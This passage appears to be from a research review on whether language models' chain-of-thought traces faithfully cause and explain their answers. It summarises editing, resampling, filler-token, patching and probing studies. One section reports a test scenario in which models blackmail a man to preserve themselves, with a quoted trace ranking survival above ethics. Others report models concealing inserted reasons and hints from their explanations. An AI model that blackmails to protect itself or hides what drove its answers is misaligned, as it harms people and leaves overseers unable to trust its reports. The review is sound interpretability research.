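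Tan used a stricter test, which checks whether the answer changes in the way the reasoning implies. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 more scattered across it. The trace contains two steps, 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. If someone changes 120 to 206, a model that relies on its trace should answer 273. Any other new answer might mean only that the edit disrupted the model's processing.

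Tan ran this test on 27 school mathematics problems for which all three models had written fully correct traces, and tried ten new values for each number. He concluded that the models followed their traces to a fairly large extent, but that other processes may also have contributed to some answers.

### Adding a thought to a reasoning model's trace

Hao and colleagues tried to change the answers of reasoning models by inserting a thought into the reasoning trace. They asked for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted thought gave a reason to leave that item out, and the model then continued thinking. The "extreme" reason for omitting Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans. The "plausible" reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

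With 50 questions and 100 samples of each, every model produced 5,000 lists per condition. The expected item appeared in this share of them:

| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The drops range from 56 to 93 percentage points, which is strong evidence that text in a trace can determine an answer. They are weaker evidence of how much these models normally rely on their reasoning, because the inserted text stated outright what to leave out. There is also no single correct list of great scientists, so the model had no contradiction to detect.

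A model might also just copy words from its reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) considers this for a model that chooses movements from images and instructions. Replacing only the reasoning text changed the model's decisions, but the model could have copied a phrase such as "turn right" without following the argument. The researchers therefore kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only its conclusion about direction, and the model's planned paths still got worse. This makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the reversed conclusion may name a direction that the model can copy.

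### Planting errors in a reasoning model's trace

When a question has a correct answer, reasoning models are much more robust to edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct traces from nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. At one of five points in the trace, they added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or another disturbance. The model continued from there eight times, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if at least five answers were right.

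Most models almost always recovered from edits to their reasoning, though early edits did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models still got more than 99 percent right after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps. In one example, a paragraph about slavery appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, and the model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem.

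The models used extra tokens to recover. A wrong step made the trace 9 to 32 percent longer in eight of the nine models, and a Wikipedia paragraph made it at least 53 percent longer in all of them. About 15 percent of the sentences in these traces normally express doubt. That share jumped after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the trace. When the smallest model took over after an edit, it solved 65 to 68 percent of the problems, no matter which of three models had written the beginning. The much larger QwQ-32B solved 97 to 99 percent.

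Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, although it added no errors. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with only about 8 percent of their later sentences expressing doubt. The traces also became 22 to 62 percent shorter in seven of the nine models and much longer in the other two. Lanham and colleagues had found no such harm in 2023, perhaps because a four-sentence trace contains few expressions of doubt to remove.

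Because every model could already solve these problems, the results don't show how well the models recover on problems near the limit of their ability.

### A repaired error can look like an ignored one

If a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the trace. But it may also have read the trace carefully, found the error and corrected it. Suppose a model ignores its trace in a share i of cases, and in the rest it repairs the error with probability r. The answer then changes in a share

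(1 − i)(1 − r)

of cases. If this is 5 percent, the model might be ignoring 95 percent of its traces and repairing none of the errors, or reading every trace and repairing 95 percent of them. The two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions about whether the reasoning matters. The doubts and extra steps in von Recum and colleagues' traces favor repair, at least for many of the edits.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by looking inside gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model, while it added three-digit numbers. They gave it 256 traces in a standard form. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed 511 to 611 where the trace uses it for the second time. A model that works from the written number should then write 641.

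Across all the steps tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3 percent of the time. At one late step, where it just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum only about half the time. The rest of the time it wrote the original sum, which it must have gotten from somewhere else.

The researchers next let the model finish its reasoning freely, and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

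| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Reasoned with the error but gave the correct answer anyway | 13.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that cancelled the error | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

The cases in both middle rows look like justifications of an answer the model already had. In one case, an edit changed the first part of 175 from 100 to 500, and the model continued by writing 175 as 500 − 325. Open corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the step or may have detected only that it conflicted with a sum the model had already worked out.

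Kang and colleagues suspected that the edit itself made the model stop relying on the written steps. To test this, they recorded the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) from unedited runs on 20 other sums. They then imposed these patterns on edited runs, so the model couldn't shift its attention away from the altered number.

| Attention during the edited run | How often the model followed the altered number |
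|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |

These figures are only for the second addition. With its ordinary pattern of attention, the model usually worked from the written number. When it could respond to the edit, it usually found the result another way. An ordinary editing test would therefore greatly understate how much the model relies on this step when nobody changes it. Consistent with this, a separate experiment found that the model followed a change more often when researchers altered the vectors in the middle layers than when they altered the text, perhaps because the checking had already happened in the early layers.

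However, imposing an attention pattern may itself make the network depend on a number that it would normally combine with other information. The effect was weaker at most of the other steps. A model of this size may also be able to add three-digit numbers without a reasoning trace, an option it might not have on a harder problem.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that certain internal features have similar effects on the answer whether the model reasons first or answers directly, which is another reason to expect such alternatives. If both routes carry the same information, blocking one may have little effect on the answer even when the model normally uses that route.

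### Letting the model rewrite one sentence

Resampling avoids text that the model would never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace off just before a sentence S and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept S:

importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

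Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If keeping a sentence raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 80 percent, and all wrong answers are grouped together as one outcome, the sentence's importance is 0.22 nats. The researchers counted only continuations in which the new sentence meant something different from S.

Researchers studied 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work had more effect on the final answer than sentences that performed a calculation.

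When the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect instead. The two results are compatible. Suppose the model writes that it will convert a number to decimal, and then does so. The conversion gives it the answer, so a forced answer improves only at that point. But once the model has written the plan, it will do the conversion in nearly every continuation, so resampling attributes the effect to the plan.

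In one problem, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts with four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero doesn't count. A sentence that suggests checking the count another way can change the model's answer, even if it contains no arithmetic.

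Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through whatever the model writes later. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The two measures agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They measure different effects, so some disagreement is expected, but the ranking of sentence types is still provisional because it is based on ten problems.

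### Stated motives and handwritten edits

A model may also repeat an idea after a researcher has removed it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They used a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models.

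Some of these traces contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These ideas were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no decision near 50 percent. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect on the outcome.

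Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes. But the test removes only the sentence, so whatever in the network or the prompt led the model to write about its survival could still affect the decision directly.

They also compared their method with handwritten edits. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options, and measured how often the model still chose blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had written at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

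The difference was much smaller right after the insertion. Handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan in 64.7 percent of the blackmail cases, and the model's own sentences did so in 67.4 percent. So the model often responded to a handwritten sentence at first but then seems to have returned to its earlier plan.

Hao and colleagues' handwritten insertions, by contrast, had very large effects. Their insertions gave the model exact instructions on a question with no right answer, whereas these edits only raised considerations against a plan the model was already forming. Unnatural wording doesn't always make an edit weak, but a weak effect from a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the trace doesn't matter.

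### Replacing vectors instead of words

Researchers can also keep the text unchanged and replace the vectors that the network computes at the trace's positions, a method called activation patching. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran a model with and without a trace, then copied vectors from the run without a trace into the trace's positions in the run with one. They did this one layer at a time and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of vectors at randomly chosen positions outside the trace.

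If the two drops are D_trace and D_control, their CoT Mediation Index is

max(0, D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control).

They set the index to zero when both drops are tiny. Drops of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, give an index of 0.67.

Averaged over all layers, the index was low for all 11 models. Phi-mini-MoE had the highest score, 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while the larger phi-4, which lacks the reasoning training, scored 0.0065. Qwen3-4B scored zero. Most of the models were small, several with fewer than two billion parameters, and the layer profiles shown cover only 20 questions per model. Two models have identical entries in the published results, which may be a copying error.

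A low index doesn't mean that the trace has no effect, for three reasons:

- In a model with 36 layers, a trace that had the maximum index at a single layer would average only 0.028.
- If the control replacement does just as much damage, the index is zero however much the trace matters.
- Attention may already have moved the useful information from the trace to other positions, where replacing the trace's vectors can no longer remove it. The researchers mention this themselves.

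The choice of method matters a lot. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014 on this index, yet Hao and colleagues changed most of its lists by inserting a single thought. The tasks were different, but it would be wrong to conclude from the index that this model ignores its traces.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) made the opposite replacement in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They took the vector at one token of a reasoning trace and inserted it at the last position of a prompt for the answer alone. If the vector contains useful information, the model should answer better.

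| Model | Accuracy, answer alone | Accuracy with a trace | Problems solved by at least one inserted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The problems came from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Some of the successful vectors came from traces that ended in a wrong answer, which is why the title says the solution "hides" in them.

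The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried every token at about half the layers. For a 200-token trace and a 32-layer model, that is more than 3,000 attempts per problem. If each had only a 1 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The success rate for single insertions is more informative, and in LLaMA it ranged from 18 to 33 percent depending on the layer, well above the 8.7 percent for answering alone. Random vectors of the same size worked in only 20.7 percent of the cases where the real ones had, so the content of the vectors matters.

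But the vector may just have switched the model from answering briefly to working the problem out, rather than supplying the solution. After an insertion, the model was free to write more text, and it often wrote out a full solution. Vectors from the first quarter of the trace, before the model had done most of its calculation, worked best. In LLaMA, vectors from verbs succeeded 41.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for vectors from the numbers going into a calculation. If the vectors mainly carried intermediate results, we'd expect the reverse of both results.

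### Causing an answer without explaining it

A trace is faithful if it truly reports what determined the answer, and it can affect the answer without doing so. In the second half of their study, Hao and colleagues followed up each list from an edited trace by asking the model why it hadn't mentioned the expected item. They counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own:

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
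|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise, the models usually gave an acceptable reason unrelated to the insertion, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields. In these cases the model reasoned again before replying, so its new reasoning could shape the explanation and still be wrong about why Einstein was missing.

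Hao and colleagues call this concealment, but they defined disclosure strictly. A reply counted only if the model presented the inserted reason as part of its own decision. Reporting a strange instruction in its notes that it didn't agree with might not have counted. The model also hadn't produced the inserted thought itself. Still, someone who relied on these explanations would have been misled about what changed the list.

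A hint can also affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and collected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, each followed by the beginning of its trace. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices in the trace, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in traces written with a hint.

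This resembles the trace-mediated effect defined earlier, but it can't measure the effect's average size because the researchers picked traces that had reached the hinted answer. Any trace that argues for an answer will tend to lead the model to it, with or without a hint. A fair average would also include traces in which the hint didn't lead to the hinted answer.

Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates with identical résumés but different names. Ethnicity and gender almost never appeared as reasons in the traces. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision strongly toward rejection, and the name affected which considerations the model wrote down. Such a sentence can therefore cause a rejection even though the trace omits why the model wrote it for one candidate and not for another.

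Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers should call many such traces incomplete instead of unfaithful. In their main tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the traces didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. Using mediation analysis, they found that unmentioned hints still affected the answer partly through the trace. So the trace helped produce the answer, even though a reader couldn't have learned about the hint from it.

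Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had almost a 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. They take the improvement for the professor's hint as a sign that single traces leave things out for lack of space. But if the rate is the same for every question, a model needs to mention the hint in only about 13 percent of traces to have a 90 percent chance in 16 attempts, and someone who reads a single trace would see no mention of the hint about 87 percent of the time.

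## Is it the content of the reasoning that helps, or only the extra tokens?

Editing a trace can change a model's answer, but that doesn't explain why writing a trace makes answers more accurate. The text may supply information the network needs. Or it may only give the network more positions to compute at, in which case other text, or a row of dots, would help just as much.

### Three explanations

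Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three explanations for why reasoning helps. Suppose a model is asked to add the primes below 20, and it lists them before answering 77. On the content explanation, the list helps because the model reads the numbers back and adds them up. On the extra-computation explanation, it helps because each token brings another forward pass, and any other use of the same computation would help about as much. On the third explanation, the model works out the sum in its hidden states (the vectors inside the network), and the list expresses only part of that work.

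Wang argues that researchers should adopt the third explanation by default. Traces often leave out what determined the answer, which counts against the content explanation. In some studies, researchers could read correct facts from a model's hidden states even when a misleading prompt had made its output wrong. In others, changing a few internal features raised accuracy without any written reasoning. Models that pass vectors forward instead of tokens have also done better than models using ordinary written reasoning on some tasks that need backtracking. Wang concedes that many of these studies didn't hold the amount of computation constant.

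Zaman and Srivastava's results weaken the point about omissions. They found that a hint can affect an answer through a trace that never mentions it, so an incomplete trace may still help produce the answer. The hidden-states explanation may also be true by definition, because every token is computed from the network's vectors and can affect the answer only by changing later vectors. Wang tries to avoid this problem by counting only hidden states that carry intermediate results. The two explanations then make different predictions when the text and the vectors differ, for example when a researcher changes a written number but the vectors still encode the original.

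### A test that could tell them apart

Wang proposes comparing an unaltered baseline with three kinds of change, two of which have a matched control:

| Change | Matched control | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a meaningful step in the written trace | Text of the same length without that meaning | Content, if only the meaningful change matters |
| Alter hidden states that carry an intermediate result | A comparable change to the network without that target | Hidden states, if only the targeted change matters |
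| Add computation and nothing else | None | Extra computation, if this recovers most of the gain from the other two |

Wang ran a version of this test on three open-weight models, using a common measure of computation. On school mathematics problems, methods that steer the hidden states beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. Written traces did best on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, by 2.3 points. On harder mathematics, methods that use computation to make more attempts and check them did best, by 3.4 points. No method was clearly best on programming problems.

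Wang had predicted this pattern, but the set-up helped produce it. In the HotpotQA test, the model's written plan controlled which articles it retrieved, so the plan was bound to matter. A method that checks its attempts adds both computation and information about which ones are good. An improvement from steering the hidden states isn't evidence of what a model relies on without steering.

On the school problems, corrupting the text while preserving the hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting the hidden states while preserving the text. On HotpotQA, it did 1.9 points more damage.

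### Dots, counting and pauses

Filler tokens are the simplest way to add computation without content. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced an assistant's reasoning with dots and found no benefit. The same year, Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained models with a pause token that gives the network extra positions before it answers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks write in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that these models improved on a range of benchmarks if pretraining included the pauses, but that adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

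*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use dots in place of written reasoning, but only if the training data also include written reasoning whose steps can be done in parallel. When the steps of the written reasoning were adapted to each problem, the models' accuracy with dots stayed at the baseline for inputs of length 12 and 14. One model exceeded 95 percent accuracy at length 10, but it still scored 93.0 percent with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

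These results suggested that a model needs special training to benefit from filler. Brauer and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with overturning this view. In December 2025 he tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems, about two thirds of them from middle-school contests. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, after one of several kinds of filler:

| Between the problem and the answer | Accuracy |
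|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| Dots | 50% |
| 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text) | 51% |
| The problem again, several times | 51% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of the model's own reasoning | 90.6% |

The gain from filler is too consistent to be chance. It also doesn't seem to come from suggesting that the model use the space to think, because changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. Since such different fillers worked equally well, the benefit probably came from the extra positions. But filler helped only about an eighth as much as reasoning did.

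The comparison doesn't show that content accounts for the other seven eighths, because the reasoning could be many times longer than the filler. Lengthening the filler wouldn't fix this, since very long filler often lowered accuracy. Claude's developers had also trained it to reason in writing, but presumably hadn't trained it to compute while reading a count to 300.

Filler and written reasoning also allow different kinds of computation. The theorems on padding imply that only written reasoning could lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Wang describes the extra-computation explanation as one about *serial* computation, so the weak effect of filler doesn't refute it.

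No filler could serve as a matched control for serial computation, because a token lengthens the chain of serial steps only if it depends on what the network has just computed. Such a token has at least some content, even if a person can't read it. For long chains of steps, the content and extra-computation explanations therefore partly overlap. The remaining dispute is whether the tokens must have the same meaning for the network as for a reader.

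### What the network does during the dots

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models processed filler. One task asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and another gave a short chain of equations with made-up variable names. On the equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than orderly ones. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as we'd expect if the models use the filler positions to work on the question.

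The researchers examined the vectors at the dots by taking them from lower layers and applying the step that the network normally uses at the end to convert vectors into token probabilities. In the atomic-number problems, the first number showed up at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

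The researchers then copied the stored vectors for the dots from one question to another. In one test, the two questions added the same number to different facts. When the model answered the second question using the copied vectors, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in its ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The dots therefore carried information that affected the answer, although the low percentage suggests that the model could still use the second question directly.

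Filler evidently gives the model more room for computation in its hidden states, which supports both the second and third explanations. But written reasoning seems to work differently. With dots, the values in the chain of equations appeared in order from lower to higher layers, as they did in a single pass without filler, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

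### Reasoning about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a standard search program looking for a path, and the path itself. For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with an irrelevant one, from the search of a different maze. A third kind of model learned from the mazes and paths alone.

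| Training mazes | Search records in training | Accuracy on the same kind of maze | Accuracy on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled records wrote a search of the wrong maze and then gave a correct path. Training with outcome rewards improved them further without making their searches relevant. In the models trained on correct records, this training could make the search worse. For the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent but lowered the share of correct paths that followed a valid search from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

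These results show that a trace can accompany a large gain in accuracy even when it isn't about the problem, but they don't show why. The irrelevant search may have let the network do more computation before answering, as dots can. It may also have helped during training, because every record contains thousands of tokens about grid positions and their neighbors, which the third kind of model never saw. Removing the trace from a trained model, or replacing it with dots, would help distinguish these explanations.

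They also don't show that the models trained on correct records ignored those records when they wrote an answer. The model trained on loop-free mazes wrote malformed search steps in over a third of its test answers, compared with a tenth for its counterpart trained on shuffled records. Such errors hurt a model only if it relies on its trace. The validity standard was also strict, since one illegal step made a long search invalid even if the rest was useful.

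A larger model gave a different result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the searches written in plain English:

| Search records in training | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| From other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Here irrelevant search traces helped no more than having no trace, while correct ones added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. The researchers describe this experiment as largely consistent with their small-model results, but it doesn't reproduce their main finding. They note that Qwen3 may already have been trained on maze problems, which would explain why it did so well without a trace.

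The small models also provide evidence on whether longer traces mean harder thinking. When the model trained on loop-free mazes solved new ones of that kind, its trace length closely followed the length of the real search (a rank correlation of 0.98). On mazes with randomly placed walls, the correlation was 0.02. As length calibration predicts, the model had learned how long a search usually is for a familiar maze, and that pattern didn't carry over to the other kind.

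### The same plan in more words

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to vary the length of the reasoning without changing its content. They sampled 25 models many times on the same questions, then paired each short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that a language model judged to follow the same plan. Without this matching, longer reasoning appears to hurt accuracy, because models write more when they are having trouble.

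On MATH-500, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models, which is close to no effect. They were 1.9 points more accurate for five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Models without reasoning training showed no clear difference on MATH-500, but some benefited from the longer solutions on the easier GSM8K problems.

When longer solutions did better, the extra text more often checked a result or tested it in the original problem. Text that only restated or elaborated made no consistent difference. So the pairs didn't really have identical content, because a check in one solution was missing from its partner. But the pairs do show that adding words to the same plan rarely helps a reasoning model.

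In another experiment, Wang and Reid compared filler with useful text of similar length. Qwen3-32B wrote the steps of correct GSM8K solutions in versions averaging 19, 139 and 285 words. Six models then answered each question after reading one of these versions with the last step removed. The 19-word version raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. All six models scored higher with the 139-word version than with the padded one, by 2.1 to 24.7 points. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

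This experiment is strong evidence that content can help, and it isolates content better than most. The models read the steps instead of writing them, so they could process the whole text in one pass and gained no serial depth. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure how much serial depth contributes when a model writes its own reasoning. The models also received correct intermediate results rather than having to compute them. Padding didn't help these models, but it may help larger ones, since Greenblatt found that more capable models generally make better use of filler.

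### Traces that are hard to read

The content of a reasoning trace can help a model even if a person can't follow it, so it's useful to distinguish the sequence as the model uses it from the same sequence as a person understands it. *State over Tokens* proposes calling the first "reasoning tokens" and the second "reasoning text".

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this on multiplication and on problems solved by building up a table of partial results. The researchers removed everything from the traces except numbers and symbols, and the model did almost as well. They then replaced the written numbers with special tokens, each storing a whole number in a form people can't read directly. These tokens worked even better than the ordinary trace for multiplying two five-digit numbers. They worked less well on the table problems, where they had to store larger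 numbers.

Wang and Reid made the opposite change and masked the numbers. In their tests with rewritten traces, this made the advantage of long versions over short ones about three times its usual size. Without numbers, a line such as "6 + 8 = 14" contains almost no information, while a full sentence still shows that someone had some toys and bought more. The words and numbers in a trace seem to be partly redundant, so removing either may do little damage if the other remains.

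An unreadable trace can therefore support different explanations. The special tokens vary with the problem and carry results the model needs, so they support the content explanation in a broad sense. Dots and searches of the wrong maze carry no such results in the text itself. Researchers built all these traces deliberately, so the experiments don't show how much a commercial reasoning model relies on unreadable passages in its own reasoning.

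### Why the answer depends on the task

In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler helped more with the equations, which have to be solved in order, than with retrieving two facts and adding them, even though in theory extra positions suit work that splits into independent parts. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations and only 3 on the sums. The chain of equations has only about four steps, which fit easily into the model's roughly 60 layers, so filler could make the chain more reliable without making it deeper. The limit on serial depth would matter for much longer chains.

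Whether a model needs the written reasoning also depends on its training. The small maze models were trained on half a million examples of a single task, enough to learn a method that doesn't need the written search. Most kinds of problem appear far less often in a general model's training data, so the model has less chance to learn a special method for each. It may also need written intermediate results to combine facts that rarely appear together in its training text.

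The same trace can also help one model more than another. In Wang and Reid's experiment with supplied solutions, expanding the 19-word version to 285 words raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 33 points, from 48 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 2 points, from 97 percent. The stronger model could apparently work out most of the added detail itself.

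## How often is the answer settled before the reasoning ends?

A reasoning trace can stop being useful before it ends. Suppose a model lists the primes below 20, adds them up to 77 and then writes another 500 tokens of checks. It may have had its answer before the first check, or even before the list. If it had the answer before the list, the whole trace is post-hoc reasoning, written after the model had internally settled on its answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to determine when the answer forms.

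### Two ways to date an answer

One way to test this is to cut the trace short and force an answer, as Yu and colleagues did with their puzzles. The researcher keeps the question and the first few sentences of the trace, then adds the marker that ends the thinking and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of forced answers. In an invented series for the primes, the answers are 60, 75, 17, 77, 77, 77, and the model would count as settled from the fourth answer on.

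The other way is to read the answer from the network's vectors while the model is still writing. Researchers collect vectors from many traces and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each trace's final answer from them. If the probe works on new questions, the vectors it reads contain information about the answer.

A forced answer shows what the model would reply if it had to stop, which may differ from what it has worked out so far. The phrase that forces the answer is several tokens long, so the model gets several more forward passes in which to find one. With four options, a random guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time. If the researcher records only the top answer, a reasoning sentence that raises the probability of the answer 77 from 55 to 95 percent seems to have had no effect.

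Probes can find information that the model doesn't use. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore defines commitment by the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and uses probes only to test whether the model's vectors reveal this preference. Probes can also miss information. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that simple probes applied to one position at a time did little better than chance on long traces. Probes that combined the vectors from all positions so far did well, but a more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself.

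### Before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. Their probe uses the vector at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", just before the trace begins. They averaged the vectors from questions the model went on to answer with "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored each new question by how closely its vector pointed in the resulting direction.

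The results are given as AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Average gain in accuracy from writing a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms: does a sentence mix historical periods? | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Social Chemistry: is an action acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points |
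| Sports Understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical Deduction: does a statement fit the given order? | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

On the first two tasks, the trace hardly improved accuracy, and the answer was readable before the trace began. The answer was least readable on the logic problems, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote. One exception is Gemma 2 9B, which on the logic problems gained the most accuracy from its traces (24 points) but also had the highest AUC.

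Multi-step arithmetic gives the opposite result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each position and layer to predict the value of A. Before the reasoning began, each model's best probe was right only 18 to 26 percent of the time. Six of the nine scores were almost identical, at about 17.8 percent, so those probes were probably predicting the most common digit. During the reasoning, the best probes were right 93 to 100 percent of the time.

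Probes could read B first and then A, the order in which the calculation required them, each a few tokens before the model wrote it. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, no probe found its value more than 44 percent of the time. In a patching test, replacing vectors in the trace could change the final answer, but replacing vectors in the question could not.

This is good evidence that the models computed these answers as they wrote, but it doesn't prove that they had to. The sums are easy, and the larger models could probably do many of them in one pass. But the prompt included three worked examples in the same format, so a model that followed them would write out every step and wouldn't need the answer in advance.

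### Does the model use the early answer?

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction they had found affects the answer by adding it to the model's vectors at every position after the prompt, which is called steering. This often turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and did so more often than adding random directions of the same size. The random directions also changed answers, but their effect tended to level off at around half of the answers, as we'd expect if the model were guessing between yes and no.

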